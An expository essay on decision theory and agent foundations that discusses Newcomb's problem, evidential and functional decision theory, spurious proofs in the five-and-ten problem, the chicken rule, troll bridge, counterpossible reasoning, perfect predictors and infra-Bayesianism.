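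An agent faces the opaque version of Newcomb's problem and is almost sure that she will take one box. She can think of two ways in which she might end up with both:

- With probability e, the predictor correctly foresees that she will decide to take one box, and fills it, but then her hand slips and she picks up both.
- With probability h, she was a two-boxer all along, and the predictor foresaw this and left the box empty.

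If she takes both boxes, one of these things has happened, so

P(full | both boxes) = e / (e + h)

V(both boxes) = 1,000 + 1,000,000 × e / (e + h)

| Relative sizes of e and h | Chance that the box is full, given two-boxing | Value of two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| e = 99h | 99% | $991,000 |
| e = h | 50% | $501,000 |
| h = 99e | 1% | $11,000 |

Dividing both e and h by a billion leaves every row of the table unchanged. As they shrink towards zero, the value of two-boxing can approach any amount from $1,000 to $1,001,000, depending on their ratio, which the problem doesn't specify. Adding a little uncertainty therefore gives two-boxing a value, but that value depends on an assumption about why the agent might surprise herself.

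In this version, the missing ratio of e to h rarely affects the choice. One-boxing is worth about $1,000,000, so two-boxing is better only if e is more than 999 times h. An agent who thought a slip of the hand was that much more likely than being a two-boxer would conclude from EDT that she should take both boxes. But she would then be taking them on purpose, which means she was a two-boxer all along and her estimate of h was far too low.

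The two doubts also concern different parts of the problem. If the predictor is supposed to foresee what the agent does, not just what she decides, then a slip the predictor misses is an error, and a perfect predictor requires e to be zero. A hidden two-boxer has misjudged herself, but the predictor has made no error. So if the agent assumes the predictor is perfect and doubts only herself, two-boxing is worth $1,000, however small h is.

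When the boxes are transparent and the agent sees the million, she knows that the predictor did not foresee two-boxing, so she can two-box only if the predictor has made an error. Two-boxing is then worth $1,001,000, however small the chance of error, as long as it is above zero. EDT therefore recommends taking both boxes if that chance is one in a trillion. If it is exactly zero, EDT does not evaluate two-boxing and recommends taking one box. Treating a perfect predictor as the limit of increasingly accurate ones thus gives the opposite of what EDT recommends when the predictor is perfect.

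Hoang's own analysis of Newcomb's problem depends on a similar distinction. His predictor uses data about the agent to estimate the probability that she will take one box, and fills the opaque box with that probability. If the agent believes the predictor knows nothing about her that she doesn't know, supposing a different act gives her no reason to think the estimate was different, and two-boxing is better by $1,000. If she believes the predictor knows far more, her act is good evidence of what the estimate was, and one-boxing is better. In the worked example, h reflects something about the agent that the predictor knows and she does not, while e reflects something that neither of them knows.

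A rare act can also look worse than it is. In the earlier choice between $1 and $100, taking the $100 was the best action, but it looked bad because it was a sign of a cosmic-ray strike. In Newcomb's problem, the possibility of a slip makes two-boxing look better, because a slip is correlated with a full box. Soares and Fallenstein, who gave the original version of the cosmic-ray example, argue that in both cases the conditional probabilities reflect what could cause the agent to take the action, which is irrelevant to what the action would achieve.

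A defender of EDT could object that the agent should not be nearly sure that she will take the $1. An agent who began with an open mind would not associate the $100 with cosmic rays, and would take it. But an agent who starts out nearly sure will never correct that belief by experience. She takes the $100 only when a ray has struck her, so her experience supports the association. CDT and FDT agents would ignore the correlation and take the $100.

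### Should you have credences about what you are choosing?

Some philosophers would reject both the problem and the repair, because they think an agent deciding what to do should not have credences about what she will do. Levi defends this view in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007) against Rabinowicz's *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002). Rabinowicz separates a weak thesis, that an agent never gives probability zero or one to any of the options she is choosing among, from a strong thesis, that she gives them no probabilities at all.

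The strong thesis would help justify CDT's intervention. Spohn, who held it for decades, reasoned that an agent first forms an intention from her beliefs and desires. She may then predict that she will carry it out, but this prediction plays no part in forming the intention, so a model of her decision should leave it out. If the model gave her act any causes, it would also have to contain probabilities for the act given those causes. A model without such probabilities has no arrows leading into the act, so an intervention has none to cut. Spohn later qualified this view because people who plan ahead or think about the causes of their own behaviour do predict what they will do.

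The strong thesis looks worse for EDT than giving an act probability zero, since it leaves no P(a) to divide by. Rabinowicz replies that an agent can have conditional probabilities without unconditional ones. For example, you can be 99% sure that the box is full if you take it alone, without having any opinion about whether you will. He would even consider allowing probabilities conditional on an act with probability zero. Hájek has long argued on other grounds against defining conditional probability as a ratio (see *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, 2016). One of those grounds is that the probability of any proposition given itself should be 1, even if the proposition has no probability of its own.

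This would give two-boxing a value in EDT without determining what that value is. The earlier example derived the probability that the box is full given two-boxing from e and h. Here the agent would simply assert one, and the problem still doesn't specify what it should be. Rabinowicz also warns that enough conditional probabilities fix the unconditional ones. Suppose you think that the box is full for 99% of one-boxers and 1% of two-boxers, and also that 99% of people with a full box and 1% of people with an empty one take one box. If you apply all four figures to yourself, your probability of one-boxing must be one half.

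Spohn originally argued for the strong thesis by identifying credences with betting rates. Rabinowicz reconstructs the argument with an action A that is worse than its alternative by 4. If you can pay 10 for a bet that returns 15 when you do A, you should take the bet and do A, because the gain of 5 exceeds the loss of 4. If the bet costs 4 and returns 6, you should decline, because the gain is only 2. Both bets have the same odds, so your willingness to bet on A depends on the size of the gain and does not measure your credence in A. Rabinowicz objects that you should accept the first bet only if you are certain that you will then do A. That requires certainty about your own rationality, which conflicts even with the weak thesis.

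Levi's main argument, as Hájek sets it out, is that credences about one's own options would make principles of choice vacuous. A rational agent with such credences would have to be certain that she will choose rationally, so she would regard only the rational options as serious possibilities. Levi doesn't count an action as available if the agent is certain that she won't perform it. All her available options would then be rational, and a rule that distinguishes rational options from irrational ones would exclude nothing.

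Hájek denies that a rational agent must be certain of her own rationality. Even if she is certain, she may still need to work out which option is rational. He also rejects Levi's use of "available", because you can be certain that you will order red wine and still be able to order white. Levi's premise resembles the step in Leong's argument that limits an agent's options to the actions consistent with the problem's description, except that Levi tests actions against the agent's beliefs. If Hájek is right about the wine, being certain that you won't take both boxes doesn't show that you can't.

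Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, argues that causal decision theorists sometimes need credences about acts. In Andy Egan's example, you are deciding whether to shoot a king. Hitting him is worth 10, missing is worth −10, and not shooting is worth 0. You think it 30% likely that you have a brain lesion that would make you miss, so shooting is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. But people with the lesion are much more likely to have the nerve to shoot, so finding that you prefer to shoot is evidence that you would miss. Joyce says you should take this evidence into account before acting. You keep adjusting your credences until they are stable, which happens when you think the lesion is 50% likely and both acts are worth 0.

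In Joyce's model, the probability of an unattractive act falls gradually, so deliberation can't eliminate an act before the agent has considered it properly. In transparent Newcomb, the agent gives the ruled-out act zero probability before she starts deliberating, because of what she sees and what she believes about the predictor. Joyce's gradual adjustment therefore doesn't prevent the zero.

One worry behind the strong thesis is that people will argue from "I will probably do this" to "I should do this". *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) quotes a reply that this reasoning is always fallacious, but that to block it we need only leave an act's probability out of the calculation of any act's expected utility. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) distinguishes prediction from decision with a case in which neuroscientists control your thoughts through a chip and tell you that they will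 send you for a walk at lunchtime. You predict that you will go. If you decided to go, you would also have a view of your future, but it would be based on your reasons for walking rather than on evidence that you will.

According to *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction*, much of the dispute is about words. If having a credence just means being disposed to bet in a certain way, deliberation does exclude credences about one's acts, but one can easily extend the model to allow them. This would explain why the betting arguments convince only people who already accept the link between credences and bets.

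The choice of words does not remove the difficulty with perfect predictors, because credences about acts are tied to credences about other things. Hájek gives the example of a man choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq who believes that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he can't have a credence about where he will go, he can't have one about whether she will worry. Similarly, if you are certain that the opaque box is full if and only if you take it alone, the strong thesis implies that you can't have a credence about what is in it. When the box is transparent, you can see the million, so if you are also certain that the predictor is perfect, you are certain that you will take one box. Either thesis then implies that you are not deliberating, and that you could start only if you doubted your eyes or the predictor.

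## How can an agent reason about an action it can prove it will not take?

A program that can read its own source code may be able to prove what it will do, whereas a person can usually doubt her predictions about herself. Logicians use such programs to study how an agent could evaluate an action that its own code rules out. The difficulty arises even in a choice between two banknotes, with no predictor involved.

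### How an agent comes to take the $5

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, illustrate it with the five-and-ten problem. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. The agent is a program, A, and the world is another program that pays A whatever it takes. A knows the code of both. It reasons in Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers, which can express facts about programs and proofs by coding them as numbers. A spends a long time looking for a proof of some sentence of this form:

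"If A takes the $5, it gets x, and if A takes the $10, it gets y."

A takes the $5 if it finds a proof with x greater than y, and otherwise takes the $10. If the search runs long enough, it finds such a proof and A takes the $5, even though you would expect the search to fail.

Part of the reason is that a conditional in PA is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. If A does not take the $10, then both "if A takes the $10, it gets $0" and "if A takes the $10, it gets a million dollars" are true.

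The other part is Löb's theorem. If PA can prove "if this sentence is provable, it is true" about some sentence, then PA can prove the sentence itself. PA can therefore prove such a conditional only about sentences it can prove anyway. This is surprising because the conditional looks harmless enough for PA to prove about any sentence.

Now let S be the sentence "If A takes the $5, it gets $5, and if A takes the $10, it gets $0".

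1. Suppose S is provable.
2. A searches long enough to find the proof.
3. S puts the $5 ahead of the $10, so A takes the $5.
4. The first half of S is then true because A gets $5, and the second half is true because A does not take the $10.
5. So if S is provable, S is true.
6. PA can carry out steps 1 to 5, because they use only the code of the two programs. By Löb's theorem, PA can therefore prove S.
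7. A finds the proof and takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The proof is valid and S is true, but A mistakenly treats S as information about what the $10 is worth, when half of S is true only because A doesn't take the $10. Thinking for longer does not help, because A finds the proof by searching longer. The earlier agent who took $1 over $100 was certain from the start that she would do so, whereas A starts with no view about its choice and forms one through its own reasoning.

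Löb's theorem can also help an agent. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) describes FairBot, a program that cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. When two FairBots play each other, PA can prove that if there is a proof that both will cooperate, then both will. By Löb's theorem there is such a proof, so they cooperate. The argument is as circular as A's, but it is harmless because the FairBots prove a sentence about what they do, not about what would follow from an action they don't take.

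Demski and Garrabrant admit that they cheated slightly by making the $10 a default and the $5 the response to a proof. They also consider an agent that takes whichever action looks better according to the first proofs it finds. If it checks short proofs first, it takes the $10, because the legitimate proofs are very short. However, someone could rewrite the world program so that it pays the same amounts but is much harder to analyse. The legitimate proofs would then be long, while a spurious proof, which bypasses the world program, would stay short.

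*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) explains why this kind of agent does not always fail. To derive the bad result, the agent has to know that it would find "if I take the $10, I get $0" before any other claim about the $10. It can't always know this, since otherwise it could prove by the same reasoning that it takes the $10, and PA would contradict itself. But someone else could supply the bad proof. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), which credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the problem, describes an agent that is handed a proof and acts on it if it is valid. A malicious supplier can give this agent a proof that is valid but spurious.

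A little doubt about the situation is not enough to protect the agent. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still run the same argument for the case where it does.

### The chicken rule

Vladimir Nesov proposed a remedy that sounds perverse: if you prove that you will not take an action, take it at once. Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, published the idea with a proof that it works. Slepnev's agent has an oracle, an imaginary device that can tell it whether any given sentence is provable in PA. It follows three steps:

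1. If PA proves that you will not take some action, take that action.
2. Otherwise, for each action, find a payoff that PA proves you get if you take it.
3. Take the action with the highest payoff.

If PA proved that the agent will not take the $10, the agent would take it, and PA would have proved something false. So if PA proves only truths, as nearly all mathematicians believe, there is no such proof, and PA also cannot prove the spurious conditional that taking the $10 pays $0. PA can prove from the world's code that taking the $10 pays $10, and together these two conditionals would imply that the agent does not take the $10, which PA cannot prove.

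Slepnev applies this to the opaque version of Newcomb's problem, using a world program that runs the agent twice, once to fill the large box and once to choose. PA can prove from the world program, without using any details of how the agent works, that one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and two-boxing pays $1,000. It can prove no other payoffs for these actions, so the agent takes one box. The agent gives two-boxing the same value FDT would, and needs no intervention to do so because the same program makes the prediction and the choice.

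Benson-Tilsen shows that, for one simple class of agents, only the chicken rule is guaranteed to work. These agents test possible payoffs for each action in a fixed order and record the first one they can prove. The only order that guarantees the best result starts with the highest conceivable payoff. This amounts to the chicken rule because, if PA proves that the agent won't take an action, it also proves that the action leads to that payoff, so the agent would take it.

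The rule has drawbacks, as Benson-Tilsen acknowledges. The agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge, and it might delete the rule if it could edit its code. The rule is also hard to extend to probabilities. An agent that takes any action to which it gives probability zero may still give some actions infinitely small probabilities, which are hardly a better basis for evaluating those actions.

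In *Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe*, Leong objects that spurious conditionals can come from facts that merely accompany a choice. Suppose an agent always pictures the number it is about to choose and no other, and a brain scan shows that it will picture 5. If it chose 10, it would picture 10 and not 5, which contradicts the scan, so any payoff follows from choosing 10. Leong says the rule does not help, because the agent never proves which number it will choose. But the same facts imply that it will not choose 10, and Slepnev's oracle would detect this. The objection therefore works only against an agent with a limited search, which might find the bad conditional before it proves that it will not take the action.

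### The troll bridge

With the chicken rule in place, PA cannot prove that the agent won't take a given action, so the agent can consistently suppose that it takes each one. But if the agent will not in fact take an action, its code may allow that action only under the first step of the rule, after PA has proved that the agent won't take it. In that case, supposing that it takes the action means supposing that PA has proved something false.

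Demski's *Troll Bridge*, which credits all of its results to Sam Eisenstat, turns this into a decision problem. An agent wants to cross a bridge guarded by a troll, who will blow it up if the agent crosses for a dumb reason. In the logical version, this means that the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent. Crossing safely is worth 10, staying off the bridge is worth 0, and being blown up is worth −10. The agent takes the action with the highest payoff it can prove. It then reasons as follows:

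1. Suppose PA proves that crossing pays −10, and suppose I cross.
2. I would cross only if PA had also proved that crossing pays 10 or 0.
3. PA has then proved two different payoffs for crossing, so it has proved that I don't cross. But I do cross, and PA can verify this by tracing my code. So PA is inconsistent.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and crossing pays −10.
5. So if PA proves that crossing pays −10, crossing does pay −10. By Löb's theorem, PA proves it.

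The agent stays off the bridge. This is understandable, because the bridge is safe only if PA is consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem PA cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. Demski objects that the agent is certain the bridge would blow up if it crossed, when it should be unsure what would happen.

This matters more for an agent that weighs probabilities. Suppose the agent is certain of whatever PA proves, crosses if it gives crossing probability zero, and otherwise maximises expected utility. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because it gave crossing probability zero. If PA proves that crossing has utility −10, the agent expects to do better by staying, so it could cross only because it gave crossing probability zero, and the troll would then blow up the bridge. Löb's theorem again turns this argument into a proof that crossing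 has utility −10.

If the harm from an explosion is reduced to 0.000001 and q is the chance of an explosion, crossing should be worth 10(1 − q) − 0.000001q, which is positive unless q is above about 99.99999%. The agent still refuses because it has not weighed the risk. It is sure that crossing would go badly, no matter how likely it thinks its logic is to be sound.

A commenter on *Troll Bridge* defended the agent's reasoning in the logical version. The agent reasons that if it crosses, it must have proved that crossing is safe, and therefore proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent reasoner can do. Demski agreed that this is not obviously crazy, but replied that a chess player can't dismiss a move as one only a lunatic would play before working out where it leads, and must work that out without assuming that they are a lunatic. The defence is also much weaker in the probabilistic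 version, where the agent can cross without a proof of safety if the odds are good.

Experience may not correct the mistake. Levine describes logical induction, a method for assigning something like probabilities to mathematical claims not yet proved or refuted. Demski reports that an agent that uses this method and sometimes explores by acting at random may cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 on each trip, before it finds the proof and stops crossing. The troll in this version also punishes random crossings. Demski considers this fair because exploring and the chicken rule both make the agent act for some reason other than the action being a good idea.

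Random exploration can mislead an agent even without a troll. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an applicant for a security guard job whose interviewer can read her source code. If she stole once at random, she might go unpunished because the interviewer could not have foreseen it. She would learn that stealing benefits her, but if stealing were her settled policy, the interviewer would not hire her.

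Demski calls the result a catch-22, because agents without the chicken rule are vulnerable to spurious proofs and agents with it are vulnerable to the troll. One alternative is to trust a conditional only if its proof is short compared with the proof that the action won't happen. A commenter suggested a similar test to Slepnev, who replied that anyone could defeat it by tweaking the formal system to make some proofs longer. Troll bridge was first devised against accounts based on proof length, and *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives an abstract version. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski proposed separating an agent's views about what an action would lead to from its conditional beliefs. The two would agree in real situations but could differ in hypothetical ones such as troll bridge. Demski had not yet found a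 way to construct such an agent.

### Are all conditionals about the impossible true?

The agent in the five-and-ten problem needs a conditional that describes what would happen if it took each action, and PA's conditional does not. Ordinary English seems to have one. "If A had taken the $10, it would have got $10" sounds true, and "If A had taken the $10, it would have got nothing" sounds false. But if these sentences are about what a particular program outputs, the output could not have been different, so both are counterpossibles. On the orthodox view in philosophy, every counterpossible is true.

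Williamson, in *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics*, defends the orthodox view that a counterfactual conditional is true whenever its first part is impossible. One of his arguments starts from the plausible principle that if A could not be true without B, then B would be true if A were. If A is impossible, it can't be true at all, so it can't be true without B, whether B is sick children caring about geometry or anything else. Any B would therefore be true if A were. The standard theories of Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis give the same result. On these theories, whether a conditional is true depends on relevant possible worlds where its first part is true, and if there are no such worlds, nothing makes the conditional false.

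Critics reply with examples such as this one. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes believed that he had squared the circle, which is impossible. Most people would say that if he had secretly done it, sick children in the mountains of South America would not have cared. On the orthodox view, it is true both that they would have cared and that they would not. Williamson attributes our reluctance to accept this to a rule of thumb. We treat "if A, then B" and "if A, then not B" as incompatible, which works whenever A is possible, and we keep doing so when A is impossible.

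He also holds that counterpossibles can be informative on the orthodox view. Suppose you wonder whether Plato was Socrates, and someone you trust tells you that if he had been, 2 + 2 would have been 5. You learn that they could not have been the same man. But an agent needs to know what an option is worth, and this kind of information shows only that the option is impossible.

Jenny (2018), in *Counterpossibles in Science*, uses mathematics instead of everyday intuition to argue against the orthodox view. No algorithm can decide which sentences of predicate logic are valid, which programs eventually halt, or which sentences of arithmetic are true. To find out which of these problems we could solve if we could solve another, mathematicians imagine a computer connected to a device that answers every question about the other problem. A computer with answers about validity can work out which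 programs halt, but not which sentences of arithmetic are true. So "if validity were decidable, halting would be too" seems true, while "if validity were decidable, arithmetical truth would be too" seems false. Jenny argues that the first part of both conditionals is impossible, since an algorithm is an abstract object that exists necessarily or not at all.

On the orthodox view, both conditionals are true, and so is every other conditional that supposes an undecidable problem is decidable. The whole field would then reduce to the question of which problems are decidable. Jenny thinks philosophers should be humble enough not to tell an established science that it has no subject matter. A defender of orthodoxy could reply that the theorems are about computers with plug-in devices, which are possible mathematical objects, and that the counterfactuals are just a way of introducing them. Jenny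 answers that the theorems matter because they show what would be decidable if something else were, so the counterfactuals are part of the theory's purpose.

FDT needs Jenny's position in this dispute, or a substitute for it. CDT can often avoid the question because it evaluates physical acts, and the agent's hand could have moved differently. FDT evaluates the outputs of a mathematical function. If all counterpossibles are true, then for an agent whose function returns one-boxing, it is true that the agent would get $1,000 if the function returned two-boxing, but also true that it would get $1,001,000 and that it would get nothing. FDT therefore could not rank the two options.

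Williamson is concerned with what would objectively be the case. FDT could instead use what the agent should expect on learning that its function returns two-boxing. This may be informative to an agent that has not finished its calculations, but once the agent has proved that the function returns one-boxing, it is again conditioning on something with probability zero.

Rejecting orthodoxy does not give FDT its values either. Huang and Wen (2026), in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic*, divide the impossible into two layers. In the first, things lack their essential properties but classical logic still holds, so we can reason normally about what would follow if gold had atomic number 50. In the second, logic itself fails, so a contradiction can be true, and "P" can be true while "P or Q" is false. Their stronger system requires every conditional to pick out at least one world, so a conditional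 about the impossible is no longer true merely because there are no worlds to check. The system allows "if the function returned two-boxing, the agent would get $1,000" to be true and the same sentence with $1,001,000 to be false, but it also allows the reverse, because the logic does not determine which worlds to pick. In Jenny's example, the plug-in device determines which worlds to pick, and FDT needs something comparable for the output of a decision procedure.

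### Graphs and proof searches

In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) tried to formalize reasoning about actions an agent can prove it will not take, and reported that neither attempt succeeds. Their test case is a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of one program. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0.

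Their first attempt adapts the causal graphs used for CDT by adding a node for the output of the shared program, with arrows to both players' actions. To evaluate cooperation, you set that node to "cooperate" and follow the arrows. Both players then cooperate and get 2 each. Setting the node to "defect" gives them 1 each, so cooperating is better.

It is hard to know where to draw the arrows. The method cannot recognise a second copy that is written in another programming language or has disguised code. The other player may also be only partly similar. Suppose it does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. If the graph includes this connection, cooperating is worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and defecting is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. If the graph omits it, defecting is worth 1 more than cooperating, whatever chance the agent gives the other player of cooperating. The answer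 therefore depends on the graph, and a list of exact copies is not enough to draw it. Soares and Fallenstein also do not know how changing one program's output should affect programs that merely resemble it or rely on a rough model of it.

The second attempt doesn't use the graph. The world is a program that contains the agent, so a proof about the world accounts for the agent's copies even if their locations aren't specified. The method goes through the outcomes from best to worst and returns the first action that PA proves would lead to the outcome being considered. In the prisoner's dilemma, it finds no proof that either action leads to a payoff of 3. It then finds a proof that cooperating leads to a payoff of 2, so it cooperates.

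This requires an oracle, which Soares and Fallenstein accept because they want to define the best action, not write a program anyone could run. It also requires a proof that the action leads to the outcome, and there may be none if the world involves chance or if other agents are searching for proofs about this one. Even with every proof available, the agent can do poorly. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game in which two players each write down a number from 0 to 10, and each gets their own number in dollars if the two numbers add up to 10 or less. A human who knows that the other player is a powerful predictor writes 9, and the proof-based agent foresees this and writes 1.

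The most serious failure occurs when we use the method to judge another agent's options. Consider a program that always chooses Low, which yields 1, when it could have chosen Med for 2 or High for 3. To find the program's best action, the method first looks for an action that provably leads to 3, and it may try Med before High. PA can prove that the program never chooses Med, so it can also prove that if the program chooses Med, it gets 3. The method therefore recommends Med. Benson-Tilsen showed that this does not happen when an agent applies the method to itself, because the agent would then take an action that PA had proved it would not take. That argument does not apply to an outside judge who wants to say what a two-boxer would have got by taking one box.

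An easy way to help the judge is to put a different program in the agent's place and see what it earns. Benson-Tilsen agrees that this gives correct values when we know where the agent fits into the world. He studies the harder method because he wants to understand agents that can recognise copies of themselves by reasoning. Nesov similarly commented on Slepnev's post that if you can already find every instance of the agent in the world and replace it, you have solved the problem that this kind of theory was meant to solve.

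In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) have the agent learn about itself instead of searching for copies. Their agents hold beliefs about whole universes, each of which includes the agent's own behaviour and everything around it, and they predict both their actions and their observations. If universes in which similar agents act alike have predicted well, an agent that considers cooperating gives more weight to universes in which its twin cooperates too. An action that is impossible in one universe may be what the agent does in another, so the agent can evaluate the action if it gives some weight to a universe that contains it. Meulemans and colleagues describe this as evidential reasoning, and it has the same weakness as EDT. When an agent is nearly sure what it will do, the value of any other action depends on the few unlikely universes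 in which it does something else.

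## What does a perfect predictor predict about an agent that could not be there?

An agent that can predict itself has to reason about actions it never takes, and a perfect predictor has to do the same for other people. Suppose the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker is infallible and the hitchhiker would never pay. She leaves him in the desert because she foresees that he would refuse to pay in the city. But he never reaches the city, and imagining him there contradicts her infallibility. Leong describes this difficulty in *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors*. Most people on LessWrong agree that one should pay, yet it is hard to define what the driver is predicting. In classical logic a contradiction implies everything, so if you suppose that this man is in the city, you can prove both that he pays and that he doesn't.

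Leong considers giving the driver a tiny chance of error. The driver draws a number from 1 to 10,000, takes anyone if she draws 1, and otherwise predicts perfectly. Even if she draws 120, we can imagine that she drew 1, so it makes sense to ask what a man who never pays would do in the city. But the answer may not carry over to an infallible driver, because people can treat the two drivers differently. Someone might pay fallible drivers out of gratitude for the risk they took, but never pay infallible ones. He would pay the driver who draws a number. If an infallible driver based her prediction on that, she would take him to the city, where he would refuse to pay.

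Another proposal is that the driver predicts whether the hitchhiker could coherently be in the city. Leong can't see what this would mean in practice. A promise not to pay in a situation that cannot arise doesn't seem to commit anyone to anything, and all impossible situations look alike because everything follows from a contradiction. The proposal also seems circular, because whether the hitchhiker could coherently be in the city depends on what he would do there.

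### Responding to an input

Leong's solution is to ask how the hitchhiker would respond to an input that represents the city. An input can exist even when the situation it represents cannot. No room can be at −300 °C, which is below absolute zero, but a thermostat's wiring still determines whether it turns on the heating when the sensor reads −300 °C. In Leong's version of the hitchhiker problem, paying costs 50 and being left in the desert costs 1,000,000. The solution has five steps:

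1. Describe each stage of the story without saying how the hitchhiker decides. He may be in the desert with the driver, in the city, or alone in the desert after she has gone.
2. List what he would observe at each stage. Include the rules of the problem, as if an oracle had told him what they are.
3. Give each list of observations a label. The label for the city doesn't stand for a world, because no consistent world contains both this man and those observations.
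4. Treat his decision procedure as a function from labels to acts. Given the label for the city, the procedure of a man who never pays returns "don't pay".
5. Take someone who could consistently be in the city, such as a man who always pays. Find the label for what he would observe there, and give it to the procedure of the man who never pays. Whatever it returns is what the driver predicts.

The driver therefore predicts that the man who never pays would refuse, and leaves him in the desert, where he loses 1,000,000. A man who always pays loses 50. We can compare the two without supposing that the first man is in the city.

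This also shows how someone can make a commitment about an impossible situation. He can commit to refusing if he ever has the experience of arriving in the city, whatever explains it. If he did have that experience, he would learn that one of his beliefs was false, perhaps his belief that the driver never makes mistakes.

Under this solution, whoever poses the problem has to specify the input. Suppose the hitchhiker might arrive by day or by night. Under most theories this wouldn't matter, because it doesn't affect what he gains or loses. But he might pay only in daylight, and then the driver's prediction depends on whether she considers a day or a night arrival. Leong accepts that the description has to include such details whenever several sets of observations fit the same world.

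Leong later added that updateless decision theory (UDT) already uses something very similar. Its policies cover every observation, even one that the agent could not consistently make. "Refuse to pay in the city" is an entry in the hitchhiker's policy even though he never acts on it, and a predictor who knows his policy can read that entry. Functional decision theory (FDT) relies on the same fact when it assigns a value to two-boxing in front of a full box. Leong suggests extending the method to other questions. Instead of asking what you would do if the thousandth digit of pi were even, you would ask what you would do if you observed that it was even. This removes the contradiction, but Leong admits that it gives little guidance on solving such problems in general.

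### Four policies and three rules

In transparent Newcomb, the agent might see a full box or an empty one, and can take one box or two in either case. This gives four policies. Write each with the response to a full box first, so that "one/two" means taking one box if the large box is full and both if it is empty. What each policy earns depends on the predictor's rule:

- Rule A: she fills the large box if and only if the agent would take one box on seeing it full.
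- Rule B: she fills it if and only if the agent would take one box on seeing it empty.
- Rule C: she fills it if and only if she predicts that the agent will take one box, and her prediction matches what the agent actually does.

| Policy (if full / if empty) | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C |
|---|---|---|---|
| one/one | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| one/two | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 or $1,000 |
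| two/one | $0 | $1,001,000 | No consistent outcome |
| two/two | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Under rule C, the possible outcomes are the cases, with the box full or empty, in which the agent's act matches the prediction. A one/one agent takes one box either way, so the box must be full. A two/two agent takes both either way, so it must be empty. A one/two agent takes one if the box is full and both if it is empty, so either prediction would come true. A two/one agent does the reverse, so neither prediction would come true, as Neal complained.

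Under rules A and B, every policy has exactly one outcome, because the predictor considers the agent's response to one particular input and every policy specifies that response. Under rule A, she predicts that a two/one agent would take both boxes if it saw that the large one was full, so she leaves the large box empty. The agent then takes only the empty box. Her prediction is still correct, because it was about what the agent would do if it saw a full box. A predictor can therefore be infallible even when the agent doesn't perform the act she considered.

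We can add stipulations to Rule C. If the predictor tosses a coin whenever both predictions would come true, one/two is worth $500,500. If she turns away anyone she cannot predict, two/one is worth nothing. But other stipulations would give other values, as they did for refusing every dish in Demski's meal example.

The rule also determines which acts violate the setup. Under rule A, taking both boxes when the large one is full contradicts the description, but taking one when it is empty does not. Under rule B, taking one when the large box is empty contradicts the description, but taking both when it is full does not. Under rule C, both acts contradict it. So you can't tell from "the box is full and the predictor is never wrong" whether you can take both boxes. If the predictor used rule B, you can, and two/one is the best policy. If the predictor used rule A, one/one and one/two tie for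 best.

Brittany Gelb's *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* (2025) defines a Newcombian problem in a way that requires a definite outcome. The problem includes a function that takes a policy and the observations so far and returns probabilities for the next observation. A second function assigns a loss to each complete course of events. For any policy, the first function determines the probability of every course of events, so the policy has an expected loss. Rules A and B supply the first function. Rule C does not, because it gives no first observation for a two/one agent and two possible ones for a one/two agent.

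None of this explains how a predictor could discover someone's response to an input. Neal argues that nearly perfect prediction would require the predictor to simulate the participant's thoughts. If conscious experience depends only on the functions a system carries out, as functionalists hold, the simulation would be conscious and its experience would be just like the real participant's, so you could not tell which one you were. Neal concludes that, given this uncertainty, even causal decision theory (CDT) recommends taking one box in the opaque version of Newcomb's problem.

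The same reasoning extends to a full box under rule A. Suppose you care only about how much money the real participant takes home, and let s be your credence that you are the simulation. If you are real, taking both boxes gains $1,000. If you are the simulation, taking both causes the predictor to leave the real box empty, so the real participant gets at most $1,000 instead of at least $1,000,000. One-boxing is better, then, whenever s is more than one in a thousand. But this reasoning works only if we drop the stipulation that you really see a million dollars. Leong's solution doesn't depend on simulation, since a function has an output for each input whether or not anyone runs it.

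### The Nirvana trick

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and decision that Vanessa Kosoy developed with a collaborator who writes as Diffractor, deals differently with actions that contradict a prediction. The theory is for agents whose world is too complicated for them to describe completely, as it would be if it contained a predictor more complex than they are. Instead of a single probability distribution, an infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be a set of distributions, with no probabilities to say which of them is right. If you know only that every odd-numbered digit in an endless string is 0, your hypothesis contains every distribution with that property. You then choose the policy π with the highest expected utility in whichever environment e is worst for that policy:

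π* = argmax over π of ( min over e of E[U; π, e] )

Thomas Larsen's *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation* explains how to apply this rule to Newcomb's problem. For each policy, write down an environment in which the predictor has predicted that policy. The agent doesn't know which environment she is in. If her action contradicts the prediction, give her an infinite payoff, known as Nirvana. With the usual amounts of money, the values are:

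| | One-boxing predicted | Two-boxing predicted | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | $1,000,000 | ∞ | $1,000,000 |
| Two-boxing | ∞ | $1,000 | $1,000 |

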